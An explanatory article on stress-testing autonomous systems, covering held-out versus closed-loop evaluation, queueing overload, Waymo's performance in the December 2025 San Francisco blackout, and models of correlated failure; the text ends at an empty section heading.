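# Stress testing autonomous systems under demand surges, correlated failures, degraded sensing and strategic congestion

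## What held-out evaluation measures and what it misses

A stress test puts an autonomous system under severe but credible conditions so that testers can observe how it fails, degrades and recovers. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, the software that moves goods through a warehouse, and software agents that place orders or edit files through other programs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) says that the need for assurance grows with a system's independence, because more independent systems tend to work in less predictable places.

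Four kinds of stress recur across these applications: demand can jump, many parts can fail together, sensors can degrade, and many systems, each pursuing its own objective, can crowd onto the same road, charger or server. Developers usually judge their systems by held-out evaluation rather than stress testing, and the case for stress testing depends on what held-out evaluation can and cannot detect.

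### The quantity behind the score

In held-out evaluation, developers set aside some of their data, build a system on the rest, score the finished system on the held-out cases and average the results. These test cases come from the same source as the rest of the data. They represent the nominal distribution, written P0, which is the probability distribution of ordinary operating conditions as estimated from past data.

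Let θ stand for the system's decision rule, x for one case (the inputs and disturbances that the system meets) and C(θ, x) for the cost that results. The score estimates the average cost

E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P0,

by taking the mean of C(θ, x) over the held-out cases. If C equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is simply the failure rate. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, use the same expression for the classical goal of design, which is to choose the θ that makes the average cost as small as possible.

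Held-out evaluation works very well for estimating a system's failure rate under P0. If the cases are independent draws from P0 and nobody has tuned the system on them, the estimate is unbiased and its error is easy to calculate. With 10,000 cases and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. Scoring recorded cases is also fast and repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as orders of magnitude faster than simulated driving and almost perfectly reproducible, whereas the same driving model's score can differ by about 5 points out of 100 between two simulator runs. A held-out set is therefore a good first test of whether this week's software handles ordinary traffic better than last week's.

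### When conditions change

P0 describes past conditions. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which developers built and scored a system and those in which it is used. The standard classification of these shifts uses x for the input and y for the correct answer. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) illustrates it with an emergency brake that predicts a braking distance y from a camera image x.

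- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change, while the relation p(y|x) stays the same. Developers train the brake on daylight images and the car then drives at night. The images look different, but the correct distance does not depend on the light.
- Label shift: the answers p(y) change, while p(x|y) stays the same. The training data contain all braking distances equally often, and the traffic on a particular road produces a different mix.
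- Concept shift: the relation p(y|x) itself changes. New safety rules alter the shapes of vehicles, and the old link between image and safe distance no longer holds.

Usage of these terms varies. Hodge and colleagues, for instance, illustrate label shift with a class of object absent from the training data. A real stress can also cause more than one kind of shift. In traffic-signal control, the subject of *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), a change in traffic volume alters the number of vehicles waiting in each lane, which is a covariate shift. The same number of waiting vehicles can also be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes, which is a concept shift. A controller trained on quiet days may therefore misjudge even a queue of familiar length.

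### Replayed and closed-loop tests

Most held-out driving tests replay a car's recorded sensor data to the system and score the path it proposes by how close it is to the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the system's actions change what it encounters next.

Suppose a planner drifts slightly towards the kerb. In replay, the drift has no consequences because the next image still comes from the human driver's position. In a closed loop, the next image comes from the car's new position, and the planner has to recover from a situation that rarely appears in recordings of good human drivers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving, explains that errors can then compound until the car leaves its route or collides.

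*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports an experiment by Codevilla and colleagues with 45 driving models, in which even the best replay measures only loosely predicted closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with published results for newer planners. Across seven of them, the distance between the planned and the human path had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score.

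Replay can predict closed-loop performance better when it uses a better measure. NAVSIM is a benchmark that checks a planned path for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for lack of progress. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores across eight planners. This is a strong result for a test that takes little compute, though eight planners with different sensors and architectures are a small and uneven sample. SafeDrive was an exception. It had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third in replay but fifth in closed-loop driving, a drop that Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for excessive caution.

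In replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, and no choice of measure removes this limit. A lane change that cuts closely in front of another vehicle looks safe in replay, even though in traffic the other driver might brake or swerve.

Closed-loop tests can still rely on familiar cases, because a simulator can repeat the situations a model trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates the effect of unfamiliar situations by running every test in a closed loop. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic, but one contains a single unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or trucks blocking the whole road. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% from the familiar routes to the unfamiliar ones. PlanT 2.0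 had the highest success rate on the familiar routes, at 85%, but dropped to 58% on the unfamiliar ones, below another model.

Scores fell most where the right response was unusual, such as stopping and waiting. When a wall carrying a printed photograph of a road blocked the lane, the four strongest models fell from near-perfect scores to zero. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated scene still completed 95.3% of the shifted routes, so the routes were feasible. The experiment was run only in simulation, and its results are not claimed to transfer directly to real roads. It does show that a model that has learned patterns specific to the simulator can score well in familiar conditions, even in closed-loop tests.

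### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles limit their safety claims to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system should work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition in SAE J3016, an industry standard, and mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. The domain for a low-speed shuttle might be a fixed urban route with pedestrians and cyclists. In an example from the standards body ASAM, the domain for a motorway chauffeur system might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather. The draft UN regulation on automated driving asks manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Guidance from the University of York adds that a vehicle must detect when the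 conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state.

The domain sets out which conditions count, and P0 describes how often each occurs, so a condition can lie well inside the domain and have almost no weight in P0. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish the domain from the part of it that a model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never have learned it because few training images contain it. A test set from the same source will also contain few images of the sign, so failing to recognize it barely lowers the score.

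Domain descriptions also deal mainly with the surroundings of one vehicle. Every car in a fleet could request remote assistance (staff elsewhere who respond to a vehicle's queries without driving it) at the same time, even while each is within its domain, driving slowly on dry, familiar roads.

### Four assumptions and what breaks them

A held-out score predicts performance in real operation only under assumptions that the test does not check. Four of these assumptions correspond to the four stresses: demand surges, correlated failures, degraded sensing and strategic congestion.

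Held-out evaluation assumes that load does not affect results. An evaluation program runs cases one at a time, or in batches that do not compete for resources, so doubling the number of cases does not double the load. In operation, cases share chargers, remote staff and computing time, so the outcome of each depends on how many others arrive with it. Demand surges break this assumption, sometimes abruptly. Dai and colleagues note that a small change in arrivals can push a hospital unit past the point at which queues grow rapidly.

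Hodge and colleagues describe the usual premise that training, testing and operating data are all independent draws from one distribution, which engineers call the closed-world assumption. Consider a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a 0.5% chance of stopping in a given hour. If the stops are independent, about five vehicles stop, with little effect on the city. If all the stops come from one shared cause, there is a 0.5% chance that the entire fleet stops together. Both cases average five stopped vehicles an hour, so the failure rate per vehicle is the same. A power cut, for example, can cause correlated failures by darkening many traffic lights at once, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025.

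The third assumption is that inputs are faithful, meaning that they still carry the information the system needs. Hodge and colleagues list faults such as a blurred camera, a loose sensor mounting that vibrates, and a software module that expects Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. They class such faults under covariate shift, which fits a mild blur better than a blinded camera. A black image is compatible with any distance to the car ahead, so the relation between image and distance has also changed, and training on more black images would not help the system recover the distance.

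The last assumption is that the world does not respond to the policy. A navigation program might find a side street that saves one driver five minutes. If 10,000 drivers run the same program, the side street fills up and the saving disappears. The recorded travel times were accurate, but they were measured when those drivers were elsewhere. This is strategic congestion, overload caused by many decision-makers choosing the same scarce resource. It depends on the adoption share, the fraction of users who run the system under test. A closed-loop test with a single vehicle does not reproduce it because the congestion comes from other copies of the system.

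### A regime that barely moves the average

Even a perfectly representative test set can leave a dangerous regime almost invisible. Suppose that a system fails in 0.5% of ordinary cases and in 50% of cases in some rare regime, say a surge combined with a network outage, and that the regime makes up 0.1% of operation. The overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 0.55%.

A system without this weakness would fail 0.5% of cases. In a test of 10,000 cases, the regime adds about five failures to the roughly fifty that would occur anyway, but the total varies by about seven between test sets by chance. A test of 1,000 cases has a more than one-in-three chance of containing no cases from the regime.

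For a service that runs around the clock, 0.1% of the year is just under nine hours. If those hours all fall on one evening, half of that evening's cases fail. The regime's share of operation can also grow. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term sub-population shift for a change in the relative frequency of the same kinds of case. If the regime came to make up 5% of operation, the failure rate would rise to about 3% even if the system stayed the same.

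### The argument for judging systems under stress

Dai and colleagues write that "operational safety is rarely about being right on average". It depends on avoiding failure when demand surges, disruptions correlate, sensors degrade or interaction produces congestion. They argue that an order placed or a vehicle sent out now limits what is possible later, so an error can spread through the system over time. Rare and correlated conditions can therefore account for most of the harm, and a design that minimises average cost under P0 remains exposed to them. They conclude that designers should also evaluate a system against the least favourable conditions within a credible range.

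In principle, an average can account for the rare regime if it weights each failure by the harm it causes. Suppose an ordinary failure causes 1 unit of harm and a failure in the regime causes 100, because stalled vehicles block ambulances. The regime then contributes 0.05 units per case and ordinary operation about 0.005. But ten-elevenths of the average would depend on roughly five failures in 10,000 cases, and on a P0 fitted to past data in which the regime may never have occurred. The tester would therefore still need many more cases from the regime, which usually means creating them on purpose.

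*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment of its own. Its most detailed illustration, a plant that supplies a distribution centre, consists of equations without numerical results. The paper also assumes that rare regimes dominate social cost, which would need checking for each application. The paper's best support is existing practice in electricity supply, where reliability standards require a grid to remain stable under defined classes of failure, including successive failures. Regional planners routinely simulate the loss of one element, allow the prescribed corrections, and then remove a second.

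## Demand surges and overloaded support

A demand surge is a rapid rise in the work reaching a system. Customers can cause one, as when a concert ends and thousands of people order rides. A fleet can also cause one itself, when hundreds of vehicles run into the same problem and all request help. Each task may be no harder than usual, but the resources they share can handle only so many tasks per minute.

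### Why waiting times rise so steeply

The simplest model of a queue has one server. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the server can handle μ per second on average, with handling times that also vary at random. As long as λ is below μ, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

1 / (μ − λ).

If a server can handle 10 requests per second and 5 arrive per second, a request takes 0.2 seconds on average. At 9 arrivals per second it takes 1 second, and at 9.9 it takes 10 seconds, so that last 10% rise in demand makes the delay ten times as long. At 10 or more there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

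The curve is so steep because random arrivals come in clusters. A server with plenty of spare capacity clears each cluster before the next one arrives, while a server with 1% to spare is still working through the first when more arrive. A service can therefore run at 90% of capacity for months with short delays and little sign in its records of how close it is to the limit.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

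Without retries, a queue recovers after a surge. If the server above receives 9.5 requests per second, a backlog of 100 shrinks by one every two seconds and clears in about 200 seconds. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows how retries can prevent this recovery. In its simulation, clients give up on a request after 9 seconds and send it again, up to three times. Arrivals jump from 9.5 to 20 per second for 200 seconds, then return to 9.5. The queue is still full 600 seconds after the surge ends.

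Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes more than 9 seconds, so its client sends a second copy while the first is still in the queue. With three retries per request, clients that need 9.5 answers per second can send up to 38 requests per second. The server is then fully busy but does almost no useful work, because it spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned. When Alvaro and colleagues cut new arrivals to 8 per second, the queue emptied quickly.

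*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for this pattern, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reports 22 cases at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. They include at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to shed load by refusing or slowing part of the incoming work. The sample covers only outages serious enough for a public report, and the researchers often had to judge from a sparse description whether a feedback loop was present.

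They also reproduced such failures in the laboratory, where the outcome depended on both the size of the trigger and how long it lasted. A system can survive a brief surge but collapse under a longer one of the same size. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. They similarly found that one surge caused a short delay, while another left a backlog that kept growing after demand had returned to normal.

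Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the collapse to two behaviors that are each sensible alone. The client software repeats unanswered requests, and the server processes every request it receives. In their model, increasing the pause between successive retries removes the failure. Having the server handle first-time requests before repeats also removes it, and they prefer this fix because it avoids the extra delay. The problem also affects servers that run language models. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* describes a practitioner's load test in which retries after an 8-second timeout raised the load by 35%.

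Robotaxis can produce a similar loop without sending any request twice. A vehicle waiting for help at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, and some of the vehicles it delays may then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described what happened to its fleet in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

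Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases the vehicle also sends a request to remote assistance and stays where it is until a person confirms that it can proceed. The filing gives this sequence:

- From noon, some signals were dark, and for several hours the vehicles crossed the junctions without notable problems.
- At about 3 PM, Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
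- At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some vehicles stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion.
- At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park or recall vehicles faster.
- The next day, service resumed except where the power was still out.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's managers explained why 55 minutes passed between overload and suspension. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they said the company wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic.

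Waymo adopted the confirmation rule when its fleet was smaller. Its post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, written just after the blackout, says the rule was a precaution from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The software handled individual crossings well, and past outages had not exposed the problem because they had never produced so many requests at once.

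#### What the 1,593 stops were

The filing reports 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which an autonomous vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. In over 96% of them, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the other vehicles manually.

Many sources, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure counts stops, and only 829 vehicles were in the area, an average of about 1.9 stops per vehicle. The number of different vehicles that stopped is not public.

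Waymo objects that even the correct figure overstates its effect on traffic, because some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. A car may also stand for two minutes in a jam or behind another stationary vehicle. The company adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the vehicle needed help. The criticism is fair, but stops caused by dark signals are hard to separate from stops caused by jams when waiting robotaxis had contributed to the jams.

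The measure ignores duration, which is a more serious weakness for anyone studying the overload. A two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but the filing gives no durations. According to SFCTA, Waymo again declined at the March hearing to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

#### The city's account

For the city, the same evening meant blocked streets and unanswered phone calls. SFCTA lists at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED there were 62 retrievals by roadside staff or tow trucks, and that first responders moved two more vehicles. One vehicle delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

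Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says these calls lasted nearly three hours in total and that calls to the city's 911 line rose by 40%. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in vehicle requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the overload that stalled the cars also delayed the dispatchers trying to get them moved.

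#### How many assistants were there?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The total workforce must be larger, since the service runs day and night. Press reports after the hearing said that Waymo had about 70 assistants, and KQED wrote that it "employs" 70, but the figure covers only staff on duty.

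The figure dates from February 2026, so the number on duty during the blackout may have been different. It also covers every city where Waymo operates. If one pool of assistants serves all of them, a blackout in San Francisco could lengthen waits in Phoenix, although the public accounts contain no information on whether this happened.

### A queue of waiting vehicles

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how close such a support desk is to its limit. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often their remote staff help a vehicle. An example with invented numbers can still show how the overload develops.

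Suppose 800 vehicles share 20 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds. One assistant can answer two requests a minute, so together the 20 can answer 40 a minute. A vehicle stands still from when it sends a request until it gets an answer.

If assistants can give 40 answers a minute to a fleet of 800 vehicles, each vehicle can get one answer every 20 minutes, and the assistants can't keep up if vehicles need help more often than that. If vehicles need help once per 100 driving minutes, they send only 8 requests a minute and almost no vehicle waits for a free assistant. If they need help once per 10 driving minutes, each vehicle drives for 10 minutes and then stands for 10, so 400 vehicles are standing still at any moment.

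More generally, let N be the number of vehicles, C the answers per minute and T the driving minutes between one vehicle's requests. The desk is overloaded when N/T is greater than C. Each stop then lasts N/C − T minutes, and C × T vehicles are still driving. (In this example the exact threshold is 19.5 driving minutes, because every vehicle also stands for the 30 seconds that its own request takes.)

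| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | Vehicles standing still | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 8 | 4 | 30 seconds |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 40 | about 30 | just under 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 53 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Requests can rise from 8 to 20 a minute without visibly affecting waiting, but a rise of only a third, from 40 to 53 a minute, increases the number of stationary vehicles from about 30 to 200.

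Testing one request at a time reveals none of this. An idle assistant answers a single request in 30 seconds in every row of the table, however often the tester repeats the test.

The overload also builds quickly. If a blackout shortens the driving time between requests from 100 minutes to 10, the queue at first grows by about 40 vehicles a minute, and roughly 250 vehicles are stopped after ten minutes. Once the lights return and requests fall to their old rate, a queue of 400 clears in about 12 minutes. This version of the model is not metastable, because a waiting vehicle sends no further requests.

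A feedback loop can keep the queue growing after the blackout ends. Suppose each moving vehicle usually sends 1 request per 100 driving minutes, and every 100 stationary vehicles block enough lanes to add 3 more. If 100 vehicles are stationary when the traffic lights come back on, the other 700 send 28 requests a minute and the queue clears. If 200 are stationary, the other 600 send 42 a minute, which is more than the desk can answer, so the queue keeps growing even though every signal works. Ending the blackout sooner would have helped, as would holding back some vehicles before the queue reached that point.

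### Designing a load test

A useful load test needs three phases to find the threshold, show what happens beyond it and establish whether the system recovers.

In the first, testers increase the load in small steps and record waiting times at each one. Waiting times alone give late warning, so they should also record how busy each shared resource is. In the example, the average wait is still negligible at 20 requests a minute, but the assistants are already busy half the time. A test that jumps from normal to extreme load shows that the system fails, but not the load at which it starts to fail.

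Testers next hold the load steady, because queues take time to form, particularly just above the threshold, and a ten-minute test can end before the damage appears. Huang and colleagues found that the duration of a surge matters as well as its size, so testers should vary both.

Finally, the testers return demand to its normal level and keep measuring, because a test that stops when the surge stops cannot detect a metastable failure. The important results are whether waiting times and the number of stationary vehicles return to normal, and how long that takes.

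Some load-testing programs wait for each answer before they send the next request, so a slow system receives less work. This suits the confirmation requests in the example, because a waiting vehicle sends nothing more. But ride orders and emergency calls keep arriving however long the queue is, so a test that uses this kind of program for them will understate the overload.

Everything that vehicles depend on during a surge has to be in the test, with its real capacity:

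- Remote staff may belong to more than one pool. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle. A fleet could have enough people to answer questions and still too few to clear a junction.
- Phone lines should receive calls from police, firefighters and passengers while the vehicles' own requests are at their peak. California law supplies a pass mark for calls from first responders, with a limit of 30 seconds to reach a person.
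- The mobile network carries every request, and crowds can fill it. In August 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, blamed a group of stalled cars in San Francisco on a network crowded by a music festival.
- Chargers and depots may fail in the same event that increases the load, as Waymo's facilities did on the afternoon of the blackout.
- Tow trucks and retrieval crews have to reach stranded vehicles through the congestion that those vehicles helped to create.

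Operators can test this without stranding 800 cars on public streets by having a simulated fleet send requests to real assistants during a drill. The drill would show whether people answer more slowly or make more mistakes under pressure. For longer or more extreme surges, operators can simulate the assistants as well, using handling times from the drill.

Full tests take a long time, which limits their number. Alvaro and colleagues say a single load test of a software service can take a day or more to set up and run. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. A model like the one above would give a first estimate of the threshold for a fleet, and testers could concentrate their full tests near it. The estimate will be wrong if the model omits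 a feedback loop, so some tests should go well beyond the predicted limit.

A stress test should mainly measure useful work, such as completed trips or junctions cleared per minute. The share of time that staff or servers are busy is a poor substitute, because in the retry example a server at full capacity delivered almost no useful work. For robotaxis, the total minutes that vehicles block a lane would also reflect how long stoppages last, which a count of stoppages does not.

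### Waymo's fixes and later events

After the blackout, Waymo made several changes, each of which affects a quantity in the queue model. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives vehicles more context at dark signals, lets them send fewer requests and so lengthens T. An internal alert now detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff can intervene sooner, for instance by reducing N, the number of vehicles in service. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, which would raise C, but according to KQED it could not say how many people it had added.

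In the invented example, with one request per 10 driving minutes, doubling T, doubling C or halving N would be enough. Doubling T is the most attractive option because it takes effect across the whole fleet at once. Halving N is slower because vehicles leaving the area may have to cross the same dark junctions, and they need a working depot or a legal place to park.

The next large disruption in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on the waterfront and then tried to go home. Waymo vehicles blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which relays New York Times reporting. Some of the cars apparently ran out of battery while waiting in the gridlock and stopped in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded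 In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), which draws on news coverage and social media posts. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and remove them.

The delay became a lasting obstruction when the cars' batteries ran out. A car with charge can drive off when the road clears, but a car without it needs a crew, which has to get through the jam. The batteries ran out only after a long wait, so a load test that held the surge for 20 minutes would have missed the problem. So would a test that started the simulated cars with full batteries or assumed that stationary cars use no energy.

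On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded streets across the Bay Area. This time Waymo acted earlier. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused service around 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One vehicle still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams before the pause.

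Waymo's response to the November storm is some evidence that it had become quicker to withdraw vehicles, but forecasters had predicted the storm, whereas the substation fire came without warning. Public accounts of the July gridlock and the November storm describe crowds, empty batteries and floodwater, but no mass failure of traffic lights. The changes meant to reduce confirmation requests during a blackout have therefore not had a public test on the scale of December 2025.

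## Failures that share a cause

The San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff because hundreds of vehicles reached dark traffic lights within a few hours. The same requests for help would have caused no queue if they had been spread over a month. The harm from one failure depends heavily on how many others happen at once, and failures can coincide even when demand is ordinary.

### Three routes to joint failure

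Vehicles, or the parts of one vehicle, can fail together because they share a cause, because one failure triggers others, or because similar models make the same mistake.

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or vehicles fail from one shared cause, such as a power cut, an outage at a cloud service or a defect in a software version. Software causes are easy to overlook because cars that look separate on the road may run identical code, and so can have the same weakness. In 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents involving only a few cars, including one in which a car drove into a construction site without braking. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and sent a software update to its whole fleet of 3,000, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

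In a cascade, one part fails and its failure overloads or disables the next. Air traffic across the United States stopped in November 2026 after a router, under maintenance during a change from copper cable to fibre, began to overload other air traffic systems. The government then closed the airspace as a precaution, and more than 3,700 flights were cancelled. This is the transport secretary's early account, relayed from the BBC by UA.News (*美国解释了此次大规模空中交通管制故障的原因*, 2026). Investigators had not yet established whether the contractor or the equipment was at fault.

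Similar models can fail together even when they are not connected. If two companies train their cars on similar images, both companies' cars may fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

Timing helps to tell these routes apart in an incident log. Vehicles that stop within seconds of each other probably lost something they share. In a cascade, failures occur one after another, following the links between parts. Similar models fail whenever the difficult input appears, which may be in different cities and months apart. Incidents often combine these routes. In San Francisco, the dark traffic signals were a shared cause, and the overloaded support desk then spread the disruption.

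### The beta-factor model

Engineers often protect a critical function by duplicating it, for instance with two braking computers or two radio links. Suppose each of two channels fails on a given trip with probability Q = 0.001. If the failures are independent, both channels fail with probability Q² = 0.000001, or one trip in a million.

The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed in 1975 for nuclear reactors, drops the assumption of independence. It assumes that a fraction β of a channel's failures comes from causes that also take out its twin, while the rest affect that channel alone. The probability that both fail is then approximately

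βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With β at 5%, the shared term is 0.00005 and the independent term is about 0.0000009. Their sum is roughly one trip in 20,000, about 50 times the rate for independent channels. Even a β of 0.1% would double the independent rate.

The formula also changes which improvements are worth making. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut the joint failure rate a hundredfold if the channels were independent, but only about tenfold if β stays at 5%. Adding a third identical channel would lower the joint failure rate to one in a billion if the channels were independent. In the simplest version of the beta-factor model, it barely lowers the rate because the shared cause disables all three. Reducing β, by giving the channels separate power supplies or software from different suppliers, usually helps more.

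Estimating β is hard because joint failures are rare. Suppose a company's records contain 40 channel failures, of which 38 happened alone and two happened together. The estimate is 2/40, or 5%, but it would have been zero without that single joint event. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 therefore provides a checklist that scores features such as physical separation and diversity of design, and converts the score into a β between 0.5% and 10%. This value is an engineering judgement, so a tester should check whether the design still looks acceptable at several times the chosen β.

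### From a pair to a fleet

A model of fleet failures needs to include more than one kind of shared cause. Marshall and Olkin, in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution* (1967), treated failures as the result of shocks that arrive at random. In a fleet, a shock can hit a single vehicle or every vehicle in a group, such as all those that use the same data centre or mobile network.

Let a be the rate of shocks that hit only one given vehicle, and c the rate of shocks that hit the whole fleet. Each vehicle fails at the rate a + c, and the whole fleet fails together at the rate c. Tests of individual vehicles measure only the sum. A fleet with a = 9 and c = 1 failures per 10,000 days gets the same score as one with a = 1 and c = 9, although the second fleet has nine times as many fleet-wide outages.

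A shock may stop only some of the vehicles it reaches, so a later refinement gives each exposed vehicle a probability q of failing. If a network fault reaches 1,000 vehicles and q is 10%, about 100 stop, usually between 80 and 120. A shock that stops every member of a group of 100 would produce the same count, so investigators cannot tell from the count alone which kind of shock occurred. They also need to know what the stopped vehicles had in common and whether the others lacked it.

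### Why ordinary correlation is a poor guide to extremes

Many stressors vary by degree, unlike a channel that either works or fails. For example, network delays at two depots may be only weakly correlated on ordinary days but still become extreme in the same hour when a storm hits both depots.

Tail dependence is the chance that one quantity is in its worst fraction p of hours, given that the other is in its own worst fraction p, as p shrinks towards zero. If that chance also shrinks to zero, the quantities have no tail dependence, even if they move together closely on normal days.

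Analysts often build a joint distribution with a copula, a function that combines the distributions of separate variables and determines how the variables move together. The most common is the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. Its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1, whereas the t copula keeps some dependence in the extremes. The table compares the two with a correlation setting of 0.5 for both and 4 degrees of freedom for the t copula (fewer degrees of freedom mean stronger tail dependence).

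| Share of hours that count as severe at each depot | Chance that depot B has a severe hour when A does: Gaussian copula | The same chance: t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The two models differ modestly for the worst 5% of hours, and a few months of data might not be enough to tell them apart. For the worst 0.1%, they differ by a factor of about five. The Gaussian copula predicts that both depots will have such delays at the same time for roughly half an hour a year, while the t copula predicts more than two hours.

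A Gaussian copula may fit normal variation in network delay well, because that variation comes from many small influences. A storm or a cut cable is a single large influence on both depots. A model fitted to ordinary days doesn't include such events, so it will understate how often both depots fail together. A t copula is not necessarily right either, because it spreads the dependence over all extremes without identifying any cause. When testers know that the depots share a specific cable, it is better to add that cable's failure to the model as a common shock.

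### What a per-vehicle score leaves out

The fleet of 1,000 vehicles described earlier had the same failure rate per vehicle whether its stops were independent or shared. Counting failures by day shows the difference. For example, each vehicle in a fleet of 100 might fail on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, while in a second fleet of the same size all 100 vehicles fail on the same one day in 1,000.

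| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given vehicle fails on a given day | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | about 95 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Days with five or more failures | about 1 in 14 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Collecting more vehicle-days gives a more precise estimate of each fleet's 0.1% failure rate but doesn't distinguish the fleets, because they differ only in the dates of their failures, which the average discards. If testers keep the dates, they can calculate how often a second vehicle fails on a day when the first one does. This happens 0.1% of the time in the independent fleet and 100% of the time in the fleet whose vehicles fail together.

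Dated records help only if they include a day when the shared failure occurred. Over 1,000 days (nearly three years), the fleet with shared failures has a 37% chance of having none. In that case, its record would look better than that of the independent fleet, which would normally have about 100 failures over the same period.

### Programs written by separate teams

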